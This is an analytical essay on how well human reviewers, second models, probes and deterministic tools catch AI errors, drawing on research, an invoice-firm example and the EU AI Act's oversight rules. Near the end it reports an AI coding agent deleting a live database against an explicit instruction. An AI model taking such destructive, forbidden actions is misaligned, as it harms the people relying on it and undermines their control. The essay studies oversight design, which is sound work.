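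In one experiment, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

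### Do better models share more errors?

Both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that the errors of more capable models were more alike. If the trend continues, the errors that remain will be fewer but harder for another model to catch. Yet Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways than weaker models' programs did.

The studies may disagree because they measured different things. In programming, weak models often made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them. In multiple-choice tests, the questions that a strong model gets wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong option. Some questions may also have a mistake in the answer key, so two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. Neither trend necessarily holds for invoices,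 and all three studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so a buyer has good reason to measure the particular pair being considered.

One way to avoid shared answers might be to look inside the models with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with ordinary answers from 15 models. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13% of the time when judged by their answers and 9% when judged by the probes. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as strongly correlated as the errors in the answers (0.28 against 0.25).

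Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. By the correlation formula, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time if the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. Reducing one model's error rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would give almost the same improvement. A firm choosing between two vendors' models should therefore be reluctant to give up much accuracy to get a model from a different family. Shared false claims varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair is more useful than knowing the families.

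Adding judges may also help less than one would expect from their number. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

They also propose an easy test that can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this total is above $500" and "this total is $500 or less". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The test misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent. Finding few shared errors this way is therefore no evidence that the models' errors are independent.

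### A person's different errors

Some evidence supports Ghanem's view that a person and a model share fewer errors than two similar models do. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 written cases. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary, physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors did from each other. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in AI safety questions.

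This supports using a person only over using another model. Physicians can differ from a model more than another model does and still share many of its errors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 4 of 40 cases wrong. Most senior physicians and most less experienced ones also got those 4 wrong when working without the model. On another 13 cases, the model was right and most physicians in both groups were wrong.

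Four errors are too few to estimate a catch rate, and individual physicians may have been right where the majority was wrong. But the results suggest that a model can be a useful check on physicians even in a field where physicians are a poor check on the model. A manager should therefore measure separately how well each party catches the other's mistakes. For the invoice firm, evidence that the software catches many of the clerk's mistakes would not justify relying on the clerk to catch the software's.

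A person usually costs more per item than any other checker, so it makes little sense to pay one for an independent judgement and show them the machine's answer before they give it.

### Fixed rules and proofs

Deterministic tools, such as a script that adds up the lines of an invoice, a compiler that rejects invalid code, or a scanner that looks for known security flaws, always give the same result for the same input. Ghanem argues that these tools do not share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of error they cover. The invoice script, for example, will find a wrong total even if it looks plausible.

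His claim applies only to "the kinds of error they cover", which is a severe limit. If the software reads a 7 as a 1 and multiplies correctly, the lines still add up. A rule that rejects orders for more than 500 chairs will not catch an order for 10 that should have been for 70. The firm can estimate this gap by sorting past errors into classes and checking which rule, if any, would catch each class.

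A deterministic tool can also make the same errors as the producer if whoever wrote its rules makes them too. If a coding model writes both a program and its tests, for example, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Zietsman (2026) cites a study in which tests written by language models concentrated on the mistakes that such models make and neglected many that people make. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests are also prone to the same mistakes as the programmers. They cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures.

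A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, whereas tests cover only selected inputs. The invoice firm could, for example, prove that the total equals price times quantity, less the discount, for every combination of items. A computer can check each step of the proof and accept only valid ones, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote it.

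A proof guarantees correct results only if its assumptions hold. The students who compared cosines in 1986 could have proved their method correct by treating numbers as exact, and their programs would still have failed on a real computer. A proof also needs an exact specification, which is practical to write for adding up a bill but not for deciding what a smudged mark means. Proofs therefore suit small, well-defined parts where an error would be serious. The firm could prove the arithmetic correct and use another check for the handwriting.

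### When the specification is wrong

Ghanem points out that errors in the specification pass every check on the product itself. For example, if the sales department specifies the wrong discount rule, even a proof that the software follows that rule would not reveal the mistake.

Zietsman argues that AI code review often lacks even a written specification. The reviewing model is given only the code, so it has to infer the code's purpose from the code itself and its training. Using another vendor's model may reduce shared errors, but that model still has no specification to compare the code with. He recommends writing executable specifications first, which are concrete examples that a computer can run as tests, such as "with ten items and five to a page, the second page shows items 6 to 10". AI reviewers would then look only for problems that such examples can't express.

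No human or machine reviewer can notice that code breaks a company rule without having seen the rule or being able to infer it. But reviewers may be able to infer many rules from names, comments and common practice, so how often they miss violations for this reason has to be measured.

Zietsman's evidence on that question is thin. Each of his three experiments used five short functions with one planted bug each, and every model reviewed each function five times without a specification. Claude found all the textbook bugs in every review. When the bugs broke specialised conventions, it found three of the five in every review and a fourth in four of the five reviews. It never found the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between two known points.

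The third experiment used four AI reviewers. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught it every time, and the other three never did. Claude confidently stated the swapped values as the correct rule in all five reviews. Another bug broke a rule about which medical codes may be used as a main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it every time.

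The prewritten tests caught every bug, which is unsurprising because whoever wrote them knew what the bugs were. The experiments also don't measure how often a producer and a reviewer share errors, because the bugs were planted rather than sampled from a coding model's mistakes. They do show that a reviewer can lack a fact it needs, and that another vendor's model sometimes has it. An accident in the second experiment also supports the case for specifications. In its first run, comments in the code stated the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because they gave the reviewer something to check the code against.

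An executable specification can itself be wrong, even after careful checking, and the tests will then enforce the mistake. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they thought the revised version had caused none of the common faults they found. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to the same specification, which was ambiguous about how to compare angles.

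One remedy is to have two people write the specification separately and compare the results before anyone builds anything. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that did this with formal specifications and used mathematical methods to look for differences. Another experiment used specifications in three languages, but one person had written them all, so they differed mostly in notation.

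More simply, the invoice firm can give ten sample orders to the salesperson who agreed the discounts and to the customer's own accounts department, and ask each to work out the bill by hand. If their totals differ, the rule is unclear or someone has it wrong. The firm can also phone a customer or compare an invoice with the warehouse's record of what it shipped. These checks can expose a wrong specification because they start from outside facts. They take time, however, and the firm has to make sure that the outside record is not a copy of the one the software used.

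### A less accurate checker that lets fewer errors through

Suppose the firm is choosing between two replacements for the clerk. The first is a program from another vendor that rereads each order slip and checks prices against the firm's list. The second is a short script that compares each invoice with the warehouse's shipping record and the prices in the customer's contract. Both use the sales department's written discount rule.

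The firm first tests the vendor's program and the script on 100 errors made by a trainee. The program misses 5 and the script misses 30, partly because the shipping records are incomplete. On that evidence, the vendor's program is clearly better.

The firm then tests both on a large collection of the software's own errors. The results below are scaled to the 20 errors the software makes in 1,000 invoices.

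| Error by the software | Number | Missed by the vendor's program | Missed by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread quantity | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Out-of-date price | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong discount | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 20 | 11 | 6 |

The vendor's program misses 55% of the software's errors and 5% of the trainee's, so its coincident-failure ratio is 11. The script misses 30% of both, so its ratio is 1. The script misses six times as many of the trainee's errors as the vendor's program does, but it lets through 5 fewer wrong invoices per 1,000. Giving the vendor's program the contract prices would reduce its misses to 8 per 1,000, which is still more than the script's.

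The script's advantage depends on how large that difference in overlap is. If the vendor's program had a ratio of 4, it would miss only 20% of the software's errors, or 4 invoices, and would be the better choice even though its errors would be far from independent. The firm should therefore choose the checker that misses fewer of the software's errors.

False alarms also affect the decision. Suppose the script queries 40 correct invoices in 1,000 and the vendor's program queries 5. If each query takes $2 of staff time, the extra 35 cost $70. At $50 for each wrong invoice, catching 5 more saves $250, so the script is still the better choice. The vendor's program would be better if each query cost more than about $7.

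The firm could also run both, which would let through between 2 and 6 wrong invoices, depending on how many misread quantities both miss. The 2 wrong discounts would remain until someone compared the discount rule with what the customers had agreed to.

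## Organising review so that checking continues

Even if the invoice firm buys the script, someone has to sort out the invoices it flags, and the firm may also want a clerk to read the handwritten orders. How many errors these people catch depends partly on things the firm controls, such as what the screen shows when they start, who else will check the same invoice, and how many more invoices are waiting.

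### Judging before the machine's answer appears

A popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step built into a task to make people think when they would otherwise take a shortcut.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI advised them but named the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. Some workers saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice.

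When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its advice immediately and 27% for people given a forcing step. The forcing steps therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing steps, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

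Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the pictures (57% right with forcing, 56% with immediate advice). These averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% instead of 72%. If that loss is real, forcing lowers overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong less than about one time in five. Forcing can still be worthwhile with an AI that reliable, but only if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

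Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A manager who lets staff choose their review screen may therefore end up with the less safe one.

The most direct evidence against having reviewers form their own view before seeing the automated output comes from a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Physicians who formed their own view first did no better than the rest, and in the last block they were less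 accurate (52% against 65%).

The 13-point gap may be partly due to chance, since an even split would leave only 24 physicians in each group. The trial also tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The trial is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

A reviewer's first judgement might not help, because it is only as good as the reviewer's unaided ability. A smudged 7 can still mislead the clerk. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw, and some physicians may have formed a wrong view from the conflicting evidence and then defended it.

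Reviewers can also start with the right answer and give it up, as the radiologists tested by Pesapane and colleagues did in about a third of cases. Working alone, the invoice clerk might correctly calculate 8 of the 20 totals that the software gets wrong. If the clerk gave up a third of those answers after seeing the software's totals, the clerk would catch only about 5 of the errors.

The step can also become a formality, because a clerk who knows that the software's total is coming may type a rough guess to make it appear. The firm can detect this by scoring the first answers separately and comparing them with the totals the same clerk produced in an audit. Forcing can fail even without this temptation. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which it did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

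Amoei and colleagues still want clinicians to record a judgement first in every case, but they treat a disagreement with the model as a safety signal, and neither the clinician nor the model should settle it. That seems the most important part of the design. At the invoice firm, the software would hide its total until the clerk had entered one. If the two differed, the clerk could not change either, and the invoice would go to a colleague who saw the order slip and both totals without knowing which total was the clerk's. The clerk's 8 correct answers would then all lead to a second check.

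### Keeping the machine from copying the reviewer

The person can also influence the machine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start. The other answered first, then pasted the case and their own answers into the model for a second opinion. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers.

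The instruction didn't work well in the trial that Amoei and colleagues cite. The model gave the same three diagnoses as the physician in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. A physician who gets back the same three diagnoses may take them as confirmation, even though the model has partly copied them.

To keep the physician's opinion from influencing the model's answer, the organisation can simply run the model on the case alone and store its answer before showing it what the physician wrote. This is a much stronger safeguard than showing the model the physician's opinion and telling it to ignore it.

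The trial gives only weak support for showing physicians the model's opinion first. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. But the model alone scored nearly 90%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources, so almost anything that moved physicians towards the model's answers would have raised their scores.

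An organisation that mainly wants the best average answer, and has a machine much better than its staff, may do well to show the machine's answer first. One that needs its staff to catch the machine's errors should not, because staff can score well on average and still catch few of those errors. Everett and colleagues report that even in this trial, after consulting the model, physicians scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and higher in 52.

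### Adding a second person

For decades, many hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021) observed 298 nurses in children's wards for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. According to *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a review by the consultancy Human Reliability, the nurses carried out over 90% of mandatory double-checks, but only 1% of administrations had a truly independent one.

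In most of the other double-checks, one nurse primed the other, for example by asking "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" The second nurse then expects morphine and tends to confirm it. Mandatory double-checks took more than six minutes each on average and were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were slightly less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, perhaps because they chose the cases that worried them.

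*Human Reliability* describes an extreme case that some nurses called the "goldfish check", in which a colleague held up a bag of clear fluid across the ward and the second nurse could confirm little more than that it contained no goldfish. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists more ordinary obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also warns that a record of a completed double-check does not show that the two nurses checked independently.

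Independent checks can help when people actually carry them out. In a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, single nurses caught 66% of planted errors and pairs who checked separately caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been independent, pairs would have caught about 89%, so they missed roughly twice as many errors as expected. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited, catching 63% alone and 83% in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, a sign of social loafing.

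The political scientist Scott Sagan made a more general case against adding people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. He identified three ways redundancy can backfire. One fault can defeat several guards, each guard can leave the work to the others (social shirking), and an organisation that feels safer can take greater risks (overcompensation). The invoice firm would be overcompensating if its sales staff began accepting messier orders because two clerks now checked them.

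Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards differ from redundant machine parts because guards affect one another's performance. He thought the same problem arises almost every time an organisation decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Yellman (2006), however, argued in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal, *Risk Analysis*, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

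The disagreement is partly about how much less each clerk catches when they know a partner is also checking, which a firm can estimate. Suppose one clerk working alone misses 60% of the software's errors. If two clerks' misses were independent, they would together miss 60% when each missed about 77%. Each clerk's catch rate would therefore have to fall a long way, from 40% to about 23%, before the second clerk became useless. But their misses will not be independent, because both will have trouble reading the same smudges, so a smaller fall would be enough.

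The firm can limit loafing by giving a random tenth of invoices to a second clerk without telling the first clerk which ones, and by hiding the first clerk's result from the second. It can also require clerks to record what they read. Human Reliability recommends that people checking equipment in chemical plants write down the pressure they read instead of initialling a form, and cites a proposal that workers record a unique number from every container before emptying it into a reactor. Similarly, a clerk could type the quantity from the order slip instead of ticking a box marked "checked". The clerk could still misread the slip, but a clerk who didn't look at it would have to invent a number, which somebody could later compare with the slip.

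### Counting reviewer-hours

None of these designs works if the reviewer has no time for it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the constraint as a formula:

number of items × time needed per item ≤ reviewer time available

If the left side is larger, the organisation must review some items less thoroughly or not at all. Naito cites evidence that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less, granted more patents, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid.

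Suppose the invoice firm has grown to 1,800 invoices a day, and 1 in 50 is still wrong, which makes 36 errors. A proper check takes one minute and catches 2 in 5 errors, so checking every invoice would take 30 reviewer-hours and catch about 14 errors. The firm has three clerks who can each check carefully for five hours a day, or 15 hours in total.

The software flags a tenth of the invoices as hard to read, and these 180 contain 27 of the 36 errors. The table compares ways to use the checking time, assuming that a rushed 30-second check catches 15% of errors and a thorough four-minute check, with time to phone the customer, catches 70%.

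| Plan | Reviewer-hours | Errors caught, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on every invoice | 30 | 14.4 |
| 30 seconds on every invoice | 15 | 5.4 |
| One minute on a random half | 15 | 7.2 |
| One minute on each flagged invoice and on 720 others | 15 | 12.4 |
| Four minutes on each flagged invoice, one minute on 180 others | 15 | 19.3 |

Rushing is the worst plan in the table, but it is the default when a manager tells three clerks to clear the queue by five o'clock. The last plan catches more errors than a full review in half the hours. This assumes a 70% catch rate on the flagged invoices, but the plan would still catch more errors than a full review at any rate above 52%.

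The plan also depends on the software flagging the right orders. If its price list goes out of date, the wrong prices will mostly appear on clearly typed orders that it doesn't flag. The 180 random checks are meant to reveal such changes, but they will include about one error a day and catch two in five of those, so the firm might need weeks to notice a small change.

Amoei and colleagues likewise prefer targeted review to checking a fixed share of cases. They would send reviewers the cases where a language model cites sources that do not support its answer, agrees with an unsafe premise or gives different answers when run again, as well as rare and serious cases.

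A cap on the number of items per reviewer protects whichever plan the firm chooses. At one minute each, a clerk with five hours can check 300 invoices, and the system should stop sending more after that. The extra invoices then form a backlog, which a manager can see and must handle by hiring, delaying invoices or openly deciding to leave some unchecked. Without a cap, the clerks keep up by spending less time on each invoice, and the records look normal.

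Hiring more reviewers may not prevent overload for long. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth has a larger effect. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The model is meant for fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can use AI to submit more work. A hospital's caseload doesn't grow that way, so hiring may keep up with it.

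### Paying people to stay alert

A reviewer with enough time may still have little reason to check carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as a machine becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation might rationally do without human review, delay using the better machine, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

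The bonus needed to make checking worthwhile can rise as the software improves. As a simplified example, suppose the invoice firm pays its clerk a bonus for every invoice that turns out to be right, and the clerk values the effort of a check at 25 cents. If 1 invoice in 50 is wrong and the clerk catches 2 in 5 errors, checking raises the chance of a correct invoice by only 0.8 percentage points. The bonus would have to be $31.25 to make up for the effort. The firm would owe it on nearly every invoice, even if the clerk never looked at one. If the software improved to 1 error in 500, the necessary bonus would be $312.50.

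Paying for each error caught is far cheaper. The reward would again have to be $31.25, but the firm would pay it only 8 times per 1,000 invoices, or 25 cents per invoice on average. When the software improves, the reward per catch still rises to $312.50, and a clerk could check carefully for a week and earn nothing. Adding seeded errors to 2% of invoices would bring the reward back to about $28, because clerks would have more errors to find. The firm would also have to deduct money for false alarms, or clerks would profit from querying every invoice.

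Some experimental evidence supports changing what people earn. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a redesigned incentive significantly reduced overreliance on AI among 180 participants, but warns that poorly designed incentives can backfire. Wharton also recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. This is another reason to use good flags, which raise the error rate among the invoices a clerk checks.

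Blame is a cheaper incentive than pay, and organisations often make reviewers sign so that they can be blamed for errors. Blaming a reviewer is unfair when they could not have caught the error. It may not work either, since someone with four seconds per invoice cannot check properly, however much they fear the consequences. Neely argues that a review step nobody has tested amounts to a signature, which leaves the signer accountable for the machine's mistakes.

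Ghanem divides the responsibility among three roles. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor sets limits and audits samples, and an accountable owner decides what the system should do and answers for the results. The owner should be independent of the team that builds or runs the machine. In his view, an operator who lacks the necessary skill, information or time does not count as oversight. If the invoice firm accepted this, the manager who set the clerks' quota would have to answer for the errors the clerks had no time to find.

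### What Article 14 requires

BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine.

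Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

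The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The invoice firm's software is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or time per item. It does not specify whether reviewers should see the evidence before the machine's answer, or require anyone to test them with planted errors. A company could give its staff a stop button and a talk on automation bias, then still expect them to approve a case every few seconds. Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness of automation bias is weak protection against it.

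A company that did only this might still break the law, because the article requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively". If seeded errors showed that reviewers missed 80% of a system's mistakes, the company would struggle to defend its oversight as effective. But a company that never measures the miss rate will not have that evidence against it. The rule for biometric matches has a similar gap. It rightly requires separate verification, but the hospital records show how easily an organisation can document two checks when the second person only confirmed the first person's answer.

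### Limiting what the machine may do

If reviewers catch few errors and better review arrangements do not help, an organisation can try to make the errors less harmful. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance and the machine may take without further approval. Any other action needs a person's approval first. A supervisor can stop the machine at any time and audits a sample of its actions afterwards.

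He would decide what belongs in the envelope by asking how much harm a wrong action could do, how quickly someone could undo it, whether a person has time to review it, whether an independent tool can verify it, and whether an attacker could influence it. He considers reversibility most important because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, a security program might block a suspicious internet address on its own if the block expires automatically, but not isolate a production system that nobody can quickly restore.

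Ghanem illustrates the point with an incident from 2025, when an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. A stored copy made recovery possible. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving its tools for undoing changes and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Access permissions or other controls outside the agent have to enforce such limits, because an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore others.

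The invoice firm could stop collecting payment automatically and ask customers to confirm each bill first. Suppose this reduces the cost of a wrong invoice from $50 to $10. With automatic collection, 20 errors in 1,000 invoices cost $1,000 without review. A clerk who costs $250 and lets 12 errors through brings the total to $850. With customer confirmation, the total is $200 without the clerk and $370 with the clerk, so the firm would do better to drop the routine check.

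That calculation assumes that customers notice the errors. A customer whose bill is too low may confirm it, and the firm will still lose $50. If more than about half of the errors were undercharges of this kind, the clerk would be worth paying again. A mistake can be undone only if someone discovers it in time, so the firm would still need to recheck a random sample.

Some proposals apply similar reasoning to medicine, where decisions are harder to reverse. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price to design and test some medical AI for use with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would then audit random samples of its work, so that safety would not depend on an overstretched doctor catching each error. This approach usefully tests the AI without assuming a safeguard that may not exist. But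 random audits find errors only after they have happened, which may be too late for a patient whose cancer the AI missed.

Limits on what an automated system may do protect least against errors of omission. When screening software leaves a tumour unmarked, it has taken no action that anyone could block or undo. The nearest equivalent is to limit which patients the software may clear without a human reader, and to call patients back soon enough that a missed tumour is still treatable.

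Other actions are irreversible and too urgent for a proper review. A quick approval by someone who cannot assess the action records who approved it but adds little safety. Ghanem would let the machine take such actions only if an independent tool could verify them first.
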